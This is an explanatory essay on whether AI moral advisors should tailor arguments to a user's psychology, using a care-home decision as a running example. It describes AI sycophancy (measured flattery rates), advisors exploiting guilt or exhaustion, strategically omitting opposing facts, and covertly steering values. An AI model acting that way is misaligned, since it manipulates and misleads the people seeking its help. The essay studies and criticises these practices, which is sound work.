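# Should AI Moral Advisors Tailor Their Arguments to the User's Psychology?

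## What it means to tailor a moral argument

An AI moral advisor is any AI system that a person consults about what they ought to do, whether it is a ​specialized tool for ethical questions or a general chatbot. Tailoring means changing what the system says, or how it says it, because of something known or inferred about the individual user. Some of the philosophers who first proposed AI moral advisors regarded tailoring as the main attraction. It also raises a worry, because information about what a person is like also shows which arguments that person will find hard to resist.

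*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017), an early and much-discussed proposal, starts from the observation that people fall short of standards they already hold. Someone may want to recycle a cup but not know what it is made of or where the bin's contents go. Similarly, a shopper who cares about hens may choose eggs by the picture on the box. The proposed software would take the user's moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and return the option that best meets those criteria, perhaps with a ranking of the others. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this." A user without a worked-out moral theory would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would derive rules from the answers and keep them for next time. A Catholic unsure how doctrine applies could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts. A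 panel of moral experts would also set limits so that the software would not, for instance, advise anyone to kill or steal.

Most of this is calculation from principles the user has declared. But Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the advisor might supply "psychologically engaging cues" to encourage compassion, and that ideally it would be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". Persuading someone by way of their psychology is different from working out what their principles imply, and much of the later dispute is about this difference.

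In practice, people take their questions to general chatbots. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, users asked what they personally should do. Ethics was one of nine topic labels for these conversations, and health, careers, relationships and money together made up 76% of them. The ethics label probably understates how much moral advice people seek, because each conversation was labelled only by its most prominent topic. A moral question about an ageing parent could easily be labelled as health.

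Surveys give varying figures for how many people use AI for personal support, partly because they count different people. Enock and Margetts, in *Large Language Models in the UK*, report that 31% of regular users turn to these systems for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that one in ten of all US adults use AI for emotional support. According to Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of US adults use AI for social, emotional and personal purposes, and 53% of those, or about one US adult in seven, ask it how to handle difficult situations with other people. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, asked specifically about moral advice. Across two US samples totalling 695 people, more religious people were more open to seeking it from a chatbot, mainly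 because they tend to seek moral guidance from many sources.

### One question, five answers

A woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home against his wishes. He is 84 and has fallen twice since the autumn. He understands that he may fall again, but he wants to stay in his house. Suppose the advisor concludes that she should not force the move and should first try paid help at home. Readers who disagree can reverse this verdict without affecting the distinctions below. The first four rows describe kinds of tailoring that can all support the verdict. In the fifth, sycophancy, the advisor changes the verdict itself.

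| Kind | What the advisor adapts | What it tells the daughter | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the user's facts | The advice, to circumstances that bear on the moral question itself | "He understands the danger and has said no, and you promised him he could stay. Try help at home before you think of overruling him." | The falls, his state of mind, her promise, what she can afford |
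| Fitting the explanation | Vocabulary, examples or length, so that she understands the same reasons | "You're a nurse, so you have seen patients refuse treatment. The same rule holds here: a risky choice can still be his to make." | Her job, her education, her first language |
| Arguing from the user's values | The premises, to moral or religious commitments she already holds | "Your faith asks you to honour your father. Taking his refusal seriously is part of that." | What she believes and how much it matters to her |
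| Targeting the user's psychology | Arguments or tone, to a personality, identity or vulnerability that makes them likely to work | "Picture him at the window as your car pulls away. You would never forgive yourself." | That she is anxious and prone to guilt |
| Sycophancy | The verdict, to what she wants to hear | "Moving him is the loving thing to do. He'll thank you for it." | That she has already decided to move him |

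Using the facts of her situation can properly change the verdict. If her father had advanced dementia and kept leaving the gas on, a sensible advisor would answer differently, and an answer that ignored those facts would be worse. Fitting the explanation to her should change only how easily she follows it. A third party who compared the nurse's version with a layman's should find the same premises in both. If one version omits a reason, the advisor has changed more than the explanation.

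Arguing from the user's own values is closest to the original proposal. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes an assistant that works from premises the user accepts, or would probably accept on reflection. In the paper's example, Flora cannot decide whether to give up meat. If she is a utilitarian, the assistant could offer her utilitarian arguments for going vegan, for going vegetarian and for keeping her current diet. So this kind of tailoring need not favour a side, and some philosophers want an advisor that reasons with the user this way.

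Arguing from a user's values assumes that those values are settled. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Artificial Moral Advisors*. They draw on research in which people's moral judgements shift with framing, context and recent experience, and they conclude that there is no moment at which a person could enter their "true" values into the machine. The daughter may care about her father's independence in the morning and about his safety after a bad night. An advisor that argues from "her values" has to pick one, and that choice already influences her conclusion.

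Targeting her psychology is harder to identify than the table suggests. Her proneness to guilt affects only what will persuade her, not where her father ought to live. Other facts can be relevant to the decision or be used to pressure her. If she is exhausted and can no longer lift him, her exhaustion is relevant because it limits the care she can give. But an advisor that saves its strongest push for when she is too tired to argue is exploiting that exhaustion. Her religion can likewise supply a premise ("honour your father") or a means of pressure ("people in your parish don't put their parents away"). Even a reminder of past regret can be innocent. O'Neill and colleagues imagine an assistant that prompts Flora, at her grandmother's table, to think about how the cook will feel if she refuses, because Flora has regretted overlooking this before. The reminder uses her past regret to draw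 her attention to someone else's feelings, which matter to the decision. Telling good tailoring from bad therefore requires looking at how a system uses each piece of data, not just at which data it holds.

An AI advisor needs only a hint of what the user hopes to hear to be sycophantic. Anthropic used a classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. The classifier flagged 9% of guidance conversations as sycophantic, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in those where the user did not.

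A verdict can also shift towards the user in ways that are hard to classify. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss with ChatGPT-5.5 how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Asked directly by the researchers, the model gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In live conversations, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisors suggested. The researchers attribute this change to the model accommodating the user's perspective. Some of that may be flattery and some may be a reasonable response to people who said they needed the money, but the averages don't distinguish between the two.

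### An old idea about souls and speeches

Plato favoured a version of psychological tailoring in the *Phaedrus* (available in English on Tufts University's Perseus digital library). Socrates describes what a real art of speaking would require, and Phaedrus remarks that it seems a great task. The teacher of rhetoric must first describe the soul and settle whether it has one form or many. He must then explain how it acts and what acts on it. Finally, he must classify speeches and souls, match each kind of speech to a kind of soul, and explain why a speech that persuades one listener leaves another unmoved. In practice, the speaker must also recognise which type of person is in front of him and know when to keep silent.

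Socrates then considers a shortcut, which he attributes to the rhetorician Tisias. According to Tisias, nobody in court cares about truth, so a speaker need only aim at what sounds likely. Suppose a weak but brave man has beaten and robbed a strong coward. Tisias would have both of them lie. The coward should deny that his attacker was alone, and the attacker should ask how a little man like him could have assaulted such a big one. Socrates answers that plausible claims persuade only because they resemble the truth, and that whoever knows the truth is best at finding the resemblances. His ideal speaker must therefore know both the subject and the listener. He rejects indifference to truth but counts attention to the listener's character as part of the skill. He had no reason to ask whether that tolerance should extend to a machine that talks to millions of people, each in private.

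### Where the information comes from

To tailor an argument, a system needs a profile, meaning the information about a user that it draws on. The user may state this information outright, or the system may carry it over from earlier chats or infer it from other evidence. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with a language model. The experiment tested two kinds of profile. In one group, a second model turned participants' answers to a long intake survey into a short prose description. For example, a score of four out of five on one scale might become "often stays on task". The researchers put this description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. In another group, the prompt contained a running summary of the previous days' conversations,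 and in the control group it contained neither. The method was technically simple, since it added about a paragraph of text to the prompt and did not require retraining the model for each person.

A system can also infer things that the user hasn't stated. O'Neill and colleagues list systems that would infer a person's values from their choices and behaviour, or from the choices of people who behave similarly. In the care-home case, the daughter might tell the system that she is a nurse. The system might also have a record of her promise to her father from a chat she had last month and has since forgotten, and it might infer from the way she writes that she is prone to guilt. She can easily correct what she said about her job, but she may not know that the system holds the other two pieces of information.

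### How to measure persuasion

In a typical persuasion experiment, researchers randomly assign people to receive a message or not, then compare what the two groups believe or do. The simplest measure of the message's effect is the difference in percentage points. If 40% of people who read nothing think the father should stay at home, and 53% of those who read an argument think so, the argument shifted opinion by 13 points.

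Many papers report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the share of people for whom it happens divided by the share for whom it does not. The odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. For 53% against 40%, it is (0.53/0.47) ÷ (0.40/0.60), or about 1.7. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of AI advisors affirmed what the user was doing, against 47% of human advisors. The AI rate is 40 points higher and not quite double the human one, but the odds ratio is 7.37, which should not be read as "seven times as likely". An odds ratio of 2 can describe a rise from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 67%, so it is hard to interpret without the percentages. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores.

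It also matters what studies measure, because people can find advice convincing and still do roughly what they would have done without it. In the same experiment, participants rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the human advice (*d* = 0.91). But they donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

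For tailoring, most depends on the comparison group. Take some invented figures for the care-home question, where the number is again the share who think the father should stay at home:

| What people read | Share who agree | How far the matched argument is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 13 points |
| A generic argument, written without a profile | 50% | 3 points |
| A mismatched message, tailored to a trait the reader lacks | 46% | 7 points |
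| An argument matched to the reader | 53% | – |

Only the 3-point difference measures how much more a tailored argument persuades than a generic argument does. The 13-point difference mostly reflects the fact that arguments persuade people. The 7-point difference can overstate the benefit of tailoring, because a badly fitted message can do worse than a neutral one. For example, an appeal to scripture may annoy an atheist. A comparison with human advisors tests whether machines persuade better than people, who also tailor what they say. The donation experiment compared AI advice with human advice and with no advice, but it didn't include a generic argument, so it can't isolate the effect of adapting to the user.

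### What would make tailoring a distinct hazard

AI advice can do harm without being tailored to the user's psychology. A capable model may be persuasive with everyone. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports such changes from a chatbot instructed to restate the other person's reasons before adding a new perspective, and never to disclose the direction in which it is steering. These techniques can be used on anyone. People may also defer, accepting advice because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who keep asking for permission, reply "I'll do it", and adopt the AI's moral language as their own standard. As O'Neill and colleagues point out, someone who follows good advice in this way is no better equipped for the next decision. Finally, sycophancy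 leaves people with a bad verdict that they wanted to hear.

Tailoring is a distinct hazard only if it does some harm that general persuasiveness, deference and sycophancy don't account for. Suppose the daughter could consult either of two advisors that run on the same model. She trusts them equally, and both tell her, at the same length, to leave her father where he is. The first writes for anyone who might ask, while the second has her profile and has chosen the picture of the man at the window because she is prone to guilt. The harm specific to tailoring is whatever is wrong with the second advisor but not with the first.

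Tailoring could be objectionable because it gives the advisor extra influence, with more people in the user's position accepting a tailored argument than a generic one. Experiments with a generic comparison group can detect that. Tailoring could also be objectionable because of how it persuades the user. Perhaps just as many people would have accepted the generic argument, but the tailored one pushed her by guilt when she might have weighed reasons. Persuasion rates don't measure this, so finding no difference in them would not answer the second objection. Anyone who raises it needs to explain why being persuaded in that way is bad for her, or wrongs her, even when the advice is sound.

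## The case for barring psychologically tailored argument

A ban on psychologically tailored argument would rule out appeals aimed at the user's psychology, such as the picture of the father at the window. The advisor could still use the facts of her situation and explain itself in words she understands. Several arguments support such a ban, most of them from philosophers who write about advertising, elections or social media. Few of these philosophers call for a ban, and some of their arguments apply to moral advice better than others.

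### Being convinced as evidence

People usually take being convinced by an argument as a sign that it is sound. How good a sign it is depends on how much more readily they accept sound arguments than unsound ones. Suppose a user reads 200 arguments, half of them sound, and accepts 60 of the sound ones and 20 of the unsound ones. Then 60 of the 80 arguments she accepts are sound, so her accepting an argument raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 75%.

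Now suppose an advisor tailors all 200 arguments to her, and she accepts 90 of the sound ones and 60 of the unsound ones. She accepts 150 in all, of which 90 are sound, so her acceptance raises the chance only to 60%. Arguments now convince her almost twice as often, and the fact that they do tells her less. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule:

odds that an accepted argument is sound = odds beforehand × (acceptance rate for sound arguments ÷ acceptance rate for unsound ones)

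The ratio in brackets is 3 without tailoring (60% ÷ 20%) and 1.5 with it (90% ÷ 60%).

These figures are invented, and others would favor tailoring. If it raised acceptance of sound arguments to 90% and left unsound ones at 20%, an accepted argument would have an 82% chance of being sound. A clearer explanation might have this effect, because it helps people see an argument's flaws as well as its strengths. Playing on guilt gives sound arguments no such advantage. An advisor can use guilt to argue for keeping the father at home, by describing him at the window as the car pulls away, or for moving him, by describing him at the foot of the stairs with nobody coming until morning.

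Selection weakens the signal further. Suppose each bad argument has a 10% chance of convincing the daughter, and an advisor drafts twelve and knows her well enough to tell which, if any, will work. If the chances are independent, all twelve fail with probability 0.9¹², or about 28%, so the advisor has at least one that will convince her about 72% of the time. She sees only the argument it picks, and none of the failures that might have warned her. Sound arguments benefit from selection too, but they have less room to improve. If each has a 60% chance, the best of twelve is almost certain to convince her, so the ratio in the formula falls from 6 to about 1.4. Real drafts of a bad argument would share many of its flaws, and no profile predicts reactions perfectly, so the advisor's actual chance of finding a convincing one is probably below 72%.

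An advisor could try to avoid the problem by tailoring only arguments it has already found to be sound. If 95% of its arguments are sound, then even at the tailored acceptance rates, about 97% of those the user accepts will be sound. But the user's own judgement adds less than two percentage points to that figure, and the rest comes from the advisor's reliability. If the advisor later became careless, the user would reject only 40% of its unsound arguments, compared with 80% if they were untailored. So tailoring does the least harm when the advisor is reliable enough that the user could simply have trusted it.

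### Hidden pressure on a weak spot

The daughter might object to the guilt-laden picture even if the advice was right. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. An influence is covert in this sense if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open, since someone who hears reasons or a threat usually knows how the speaker is trying to influence her. A victim of manipulation finds out afterwards, if at all, and then feels used. Manipulation harms her autonomy because she acted on motives she didn't understand, and somebody else had partly decided how she should live.

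Personal data matter here because each person has particular fears, hopes and money troubles that can be weak spots, in addition to the biases everyone shares. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless". Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them, but did not deny that it could. A moral advisor may not need to detect anything, because people often begin by explaining what is troubling them.

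The daughter can read every word of the picture of her father at the window, but she can't see why the advisor chose it. Susser and colleagues hold that once a person knows about an influence, she can take it into account like any other. On that view, the advisor could remove the wrong by adding, "I chose this image because you seem prone to guilt", though the image would probably lose much of its force. Benn and Lazar disagree in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021). They think many of our weaknesses are just as decisive when we know that someone is exploiting them, so manipulation can be entirely transparent. If they are right, disclosure would not protect the daughter, and the case for barring the practice outright is stronger.

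Even clear manipulation isn't always wrong, all things considered. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level plausibly manipulates its customers, but they allow that the benefit might justify it. A supporter of a ban therefore also has to show that the benefits of psychological targeting in moral advice are too small or too uncertain to make up for the harm.

### When nobody intends it

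Another difficulty with calling a chatbot manipulative is that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention, or at least an attitude, on the manipulator's part, as Graff (2025) points out in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*. Writing about social media feeds, he considers whether the intention could belong to the company, its employees or the algorithm, and finds none of these answers satisfactory. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and a company controls its public statements too tightly for them to be good evidence of any. Individual employees may never have intended, or even foreseen, what their product does. The claim that an algorithm intends anything is highly controversial.

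For AI advisors, the difficulty arises only in some cases. If an operator instructs the model to use the customer's anxieties, the intention is clear. But if developers train a model to give answers that users rate highly, and it learns that guilt works on people who write like the daughter, it may target her psychology even though nobody wanted it to.

Graff considers a repair by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues, who propose that a machine's behaviour can count as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence people in the relevant way. This separates a feed that has learned to show concert advertisements to lonely users from a friend who happens to suggest a concert on a lonely evening and would have sent the same message anyway. Graff thinks the proposal is on the right lines but hard to apply, because often nobody can explain why a complex neural network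 produced a particular output.

Graff therefore asks whether online influence is negligent, rather than whether it is manipulative. He holds that such influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. Intent doesn't settle fault, just as a landlord whose building collapses on the tenants is at fault whatever he intended. Graff divides autonomy into two parts. A person must be able to act on considerations that really count in favour of what she does, and her choices must fit reasonably well with her longer-term commitments and plans. A feed can undermine the first by appealing to irrational fears and the second by influencing her while she is in a passing mood.

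On Graff's account, it matters little whether anyone meant to exploit the daughter's guilt. If she has long believed that old people should run their own lives, an argument from that belief helps her act coherently, even if the advisor found the belief in her profile. An image that works because she is exhausted at midnight doesn't help her act coherently. Graff offers these conditions as grounds for suspicion rather than as a test that settles individual cases, and autonomy in his sense comes in degrees. His approach therefore avoids the puzzle about intention, but the case for a ban then depends on evidence of how large the risk is.

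### People as mere means

Fleur Jongepier and Jan Willem Wieland don't want the moral verdict to depend on such evidence. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), they discuss political microtargeting, in which campaigns fit their messages to individual voters. If the wrong lay only in the effects, a campaign that tried to exploit voters' fears and failed would have done nothing wrong. Jongepier and Wieland quote a colleague who was bothered by personalised shoe advertisements because of "their indifferent attitude towards me", not out of worry about buying the wrong pair.

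They explain what is wrong with that attitude by adapting Kant's idea that one must not use people merely as means. Following the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, they hold that one person uses another merely as a means unless, as a matter of principle, the first would do so only with the other's genuine consent. Actual consent is not enough if the first person would have carried on without it. In one of their examples, a company called Oxbridge Analytica profiles people's moral principles in order to elect a fascist. A user named Frank sincerely approves, but the company assumes that nobody consents, and its chief executive would laugh with contempt on hearing that Frank did. The company therefore uses Frank merely as a means, as it does everybody else.

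Jongepier and Wieland accept that political microtargeting could be respectful, for instance if a party addressed citizens' particular concerns and cared about their answer. They think this is unlikely in practice, and conclude that a ban would not be an exaggerated response.

Jongepier and Wieland think it makes no difference that a political party wants votes while a moral advisor may aim only to help the daughter choose well. Someone who gets your money by a false promise has still used you, even if they give it all to your favourite charity. By the same reasoning, a good aim doesn't excuse frightening her into the right decision.

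The treatment is harder to fault when the user asks for it. The daughter might write, "I know I'll talk myself out of this, so be hard on me." An advisor that obliges, and would stop if she changed her mind, respects her consent. Here the argument supports requiring advisors to ask permission, which is weaker than a ban. Jongepier and Wieland consider the view that some treatment is wrong no matter who agrees to it. That view would support a ban even for users who consent, but they report that they disagree with each other about it.

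It is controversial whether a program can have an attitude to its users, so this argument has to apply to the people who build and deploy it. That is less of a problem here than for accounts that require an intention to manipulate, because Jongepier and Wieland count negligence as a failure to care. A developer who never considered whether users would agree to psychological targeting can be at fault without having planned to exploit anyone.

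### When every argument is sound

An advisor could target its arguments without using guilt or fear, by using a profile only to decide which true and relevant reasons to mention. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion can be wrong, although many philosophers treat it as the innocent alternative to manipulation. They count persuasion as rational when one person intentionally changes another's mind only by giving her reasons, and she changes it because she recognises those reasons. They argue that such persuasion can share some of the features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong, which include inducing mistakes and treating someone as less than a rational equal.

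Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be a paternalistic wrong of this kind if it comes from doubt about her ability to decide, conveys that doubt and intrudes on a matter that is hers to settle. An advisor that kept giving the daughter reasons after she had said she wanted to think alone would be a fair example. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but locates the wrong in acting against the person's will. On either view, most of the objection disappears when someone asks for advice, because she has invited reasons. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, even treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents.

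However, the daughter has not asked the advisor to decide which reasons she can cope with. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, the paternalism is epistemic, meaning that it interferes with a person's inquiry to improve her beliefs. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a version of this. Anna, who firmly supports a right to abortion, is discussing the subject with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she does say is true and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

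Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and gives it five conditions. The persuader wants to convince the other person of a claim. She believes the claim is true and justified. She knows of accurate information that the other person might count as important evidence against it. She deliberately leaves that information out because it might lead him to the wrong conclusion. Finally, he has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey argues that Anna disregards Bob's consent, his standing as a thinker and his control over his own life. Her strategy also fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it works only while Bob doesn't know about it.

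An AI advisor could easily meet these conditions. Suppose it has concluded that the father should stay at home, and it leaves out the death rate after falls in men of his age because the daughter's profile suggests that the figure would make her panic. She would expect a one-sided case from a barrister or a salesman and could look elsewhere for the rest, but nothing warns her to expect one from a general advisor. Breakey allows people who are short of time to present only their strongest points, but that excuse is weaker in a long discussion, and a chatbot can always add more.

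Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, reaches a similar conclusion about a politician named Peter. Peter never lies and has good arguments for all his policies, but he shows each voter only those likely to win that voter over. According to Mitchell, this violates the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires. A stranger who gives you directions to the station without mentioning that the road is one-way misleads you, even though he says nothing false. Similarly, each of Peter's voters sees a different part of what he stands for and thinks it is the whole.

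When a moral advisor tailors its arguments, users may mistake a selection of reasons for the whole case. Two sisters could consult the same advisor about their father and later find that neither had heard the reason that mattered most to the other. The natural remedy is to give both sisters both reasons. This argument therefore supports a duty to mention important opposing reasons more directly than it supports a ban on psychological profiles. It also counts against an untailored argument that omits the same reasons.

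### Arguments nobody else hears

Most users never compare what an AI system has told them, and Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, thinks this makes personalised influence hard to hold to account. He discusses nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, such as warning labels on sugary drinks. When everyone sees the same label, people can argue about whether it is accurate or patronising. If an AI system warns one person and not the next, they have no shared experience to argue from. A general notice that the system "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be of little use, like a cookie banner.

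Public scrutiny also helps expose bad moral arguments. If an advisor gave everybody the same bad argument for keeping frail parents at home, a nurse could refute it in a newspaper and thousands of families would benefit. When the advisor writes a separate argument for each family, her refutation may help only one. A ban on tailoring would restore only part of this scrutiny, since chatbot conversations are private and varied even when the advisor has no profile of the user. But it would prevent the advisor from withholding its worst arguments from the people most likely to notice their flaws.

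Benn and Lazar agree that tailoring a message can be manipulative, especially if people would resist on learning how the sender had chosen it, but they call it "arguably not a cardinal sin". Ordinary advertising also exploits biases, and targeted advertising has only a small chance of swaying any one person. In their view, how bad manipulation is depends on how likely it is to succeed and how much worse it makes the person's choice. By that standard, an advisor that plays on the daughter's guilt to lead her to a good decision does little wrong, whereas by Jongepier and Wieland's standard it does wrong even if she ignores the advice.

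Benn and Lazar worry more about power. They use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that rarely changes any given person's mind but reliably shifts a population by a few points. It lets a small number of companies sway whole societies without legitimate authority. A ban on psychological tailoring would leave most of that power in place, because a company could still send one carefully chosen generic argument to hundreds of millions of people. Anyone mainly concerned about power would want to know who controls the advisor's values and who can overrule them, whether or not it tailors its arguments.

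This is a good reason not to expect too much from a ban, but it doesn't show that tailoring is harmless. Critics can at least read a generic argument and answer it in public. And Benn and Lazar base their low estimate of the danger to individuals mainly on advertising. People mostly try to ignore advertisements, whereas the daughter has come to the advisor for help deciding.

### Moral questions have no outside check

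Hidden pressure and disregard for consent are objectionable on any subject, but other objections to tailoring have special force for moral questions. A driver who follows bad directions finds out on reaching the wrong town. The daughter will find out whether her father falls again, but that won't tell her whether it was right to respect his refusal. She can check the cost of home care and the odds of another fall. To judge how much his independence matters against his safety, she can consult her other convictions and people she trusts, but beyond that she has to rely on whether the argument seems right to her. Psychological tailoring makes that impression less reliable. Private arguments also do more damage on moral questions because they aren't exposed to public criticism, which matters more where there is no other test.

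O'Neill and colleagues also argue that a user could hardly ever confirm that an assistant was aligning her decisions with her own values, because its designers' values enter through countless choices she can't inspect, down to the order in which it lists her options. Its model of her moral character would also interest employers, landlords and prospective spouses, and a blackmailer could use it. Any detailed moral profile carries these dangers, even if the advisor uses it only to argue from the user's declared principles.

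Moral decisions may also require a kind of understanding that other decisions don't. Buying shoes for a silly reason doesn't make them worse shoes. But O'Neill and colleagues discuss the view, taken from the philosopher Nickel, that acting morally means acting from a grasp of the reasons that justify the act. If Flora eats her grandmother's chicken only because the assistant recommended it, and doesn't see that accepting the dish shows respect, her action may not be a moral one. The same could be true of the daughter, even though she has heard an argument. Her father's informed refusal may justify leaving him at home, but she might do it to escape a painful image instead.

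Not every philosopher accepts this requirement, and feelings can't always be separated from reasons. Guilt at the thought of breaking a promise may be how the daughter recognises that the promise binds her, so an advisor that stirred that guilt might be pointing to a reason. The case is harder when the feeling would be just as strong if there were no promise.

A medicines agency can forbid false claims about a drug because trials show which claims are false, but no agency has a comparable way to tell sound moral arguments from unsound ones. A regulator therefore can't ban psychological tailoring only when the advisor is wrong. Supporters of a ban can reasonably say that this leaves regulators with rules about how advisors argue, such as a ban on tailoring itself.

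### The Socratic assistant

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed a "Socratic Assistant" that would avoid much of this by not arguing for a verdict. O'Neill and colleagues describe it as a partner in dialogue that tests the user's beliefs for empirical, logical and ethical rigour. The moral philosopher Jon Rueda, who defends the idea with a colleague, explains in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023) that the assistant would never tell people what to do, but would help them consider the facts, reason more consistently and see where their arguments are weak. It might ask the daughter what her promise to her father covered, or whether she would want her own children to overrule her at 84.

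An advisor that isn't promoting a verdict has less reason to choose whatever will persuade her. But questions can push people too. Asking "Could you live with yourself if he died in there?" pushes her in the same way as the picture at the window. Koralus gives a milder example, a food delivery app that asks hurried customers whether they have seen what is most popular today. The question plays on a fear of missing out, which few people would endorse as a reason for choosing dinner.

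Koralus proposes to distinguish good questions from bad ones by how they affect the user's judgement. A judgement is in "erotetic equilibrium" if it would survive a suitable range of further questions. In his view, philosophy helps people reach that state, whereas rhetoric changes their minds whether or not this helps them find the truth. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the central questions and lets them answer for themselves. The tutor's own opinion still affects which questions come up, but students can reach different answers from the tutor's and may never learn what the tutor thinks.

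Rueda himself warns that Socratic assistants could nudge people, make them dependent and collect sensitive data, and critics such as Lang doubt that these assistants can be open to rival values. Socratic assistants can also be personalised. Koralus wants his system to be "highly personalized", with strict privacy and under the user's control, so that it can find the questions that matter to her and that she hasn't yet faced. A Socratic assistant that knew the daughter was prone to guilt might ask whether she would decide the same way on a day when she felt none.

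## The case that good moral advice must be tailored

An advisor that knew nothing about the daughter could tell her that independence matters, that safety matters too, and that families differ, but she already knows all that. People who defend tailoring think moral advice is of little use unless it starts from the situation and commitments of the person who asks. Some add that untailored advice is less neutral than it looks.

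### Why a ready-made creed falls short

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares generic advisors, which have a creed built in, with personalised ones, which are meant to help people live better by their own standards. Simple generic advisors already exist, such as "Father Justin", a Catholic chatbot, and DigiDan, a language model adapted to answer as the philosopher Daniel Dennett would.

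Lang first objects that nobody can sensibly choose a generic advisor without already partly accepting its views. Someone who wonders whether the Stoics were right about grief has no good reason to consult the Stoic advisor over the Calvinist one. Most people also don't hold a single theory. They care about friendship, freedom, promises and perhaps a faith, and they weigh these in their own way. Even a devoted follower of some philosopher will disagree with that philosopher about something, and a personalised advisor can allow for that.

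He also thinks that moral decisions belong to particular people. One of his examples is a daughter deciding on care for a parent at the end of life, where a lecture on autonomy and beneficence doesn't cover everything that matters. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he describes some of these decisions as "hard choices", in which the options are on a par and no further fact would settle the matter. The person then has to settle it by committing to one option. An advisor can't do that for the daughter, but it can help her see whether she faces such a choice, remind her what she promised and why, and work out what each option would mean for her home and working hours.

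Finally, a generic advisor can't change as its user does. Lang imagines a "Benthamite Outcomocrat" that is as confident in its utilitarian calculations after a thousand days as it was on the first. A user who starts to doubt utilitarianism gets a defence of it every time, which is tiresome and may also stop her thinking her doubts through.

The point about particular decisions mostly supports using the facts of the user's situation, and the other two points support arguing from her values. All three apply most strongly to an advisor with a fixed creed, but most people don't consult one. A general chatbot without a profile has no declared creed, and it can ask the daughter what she promised. Lang concedes that part of his criticism doesn't apply to Socratic assistants either, but he doubts that they are as open as they sound, because something has to determine which questions they ask.

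### Changing her mind or losing her nerve

The user's own values change, and Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. His imagined advisor uses what the user tells it, and perhaps records of her behaviour, to build one model of who she is and another of who she would like to be. When she asks a question, the advisor looks for the answer most likely to narrow the gap between the two.

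Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. The advisor reminds her of her ideals, and she replies that they aren't hers. Lang sees three possible explanations:

- The advisor's model of her was wrong. She will probably say that she *never* held those ideals.
- Her values have really changed. She will probably say that she *no longer* holds them.
- She still holds them but finds them hard to live by, and she is deceiving the advisor or herself.

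In the third case, the daughter may use the same words as in either of the others. If she said in the spring that her father should run his own life, and says after he has fallen twice that she no longer believes it, she may have learned something about danger, or she may be worn out and looking for permission. An advisor that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says now and so indulges every lapse. One that "drops anchor" holds her to what she said at the start, and would treat a real change of heart as weakness.

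Lang uses the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of inner conflict to tell these apart. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but her love of mountains doesn't contradict her love of Beethoven. The vegetarian's conflict goes deeper, because the taste of meat still moves her even though, from the outlook she endorses on reflection, it is no reason to eat it. Lang thinks the advisor should by default support the outlook she endorses, but leave it open to challenge. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who lies to slave hunters to protect Jim and believes he is doing wrong, so an advisor that never questioned the outlook Huck endorsed would have helped him hand Jim over.

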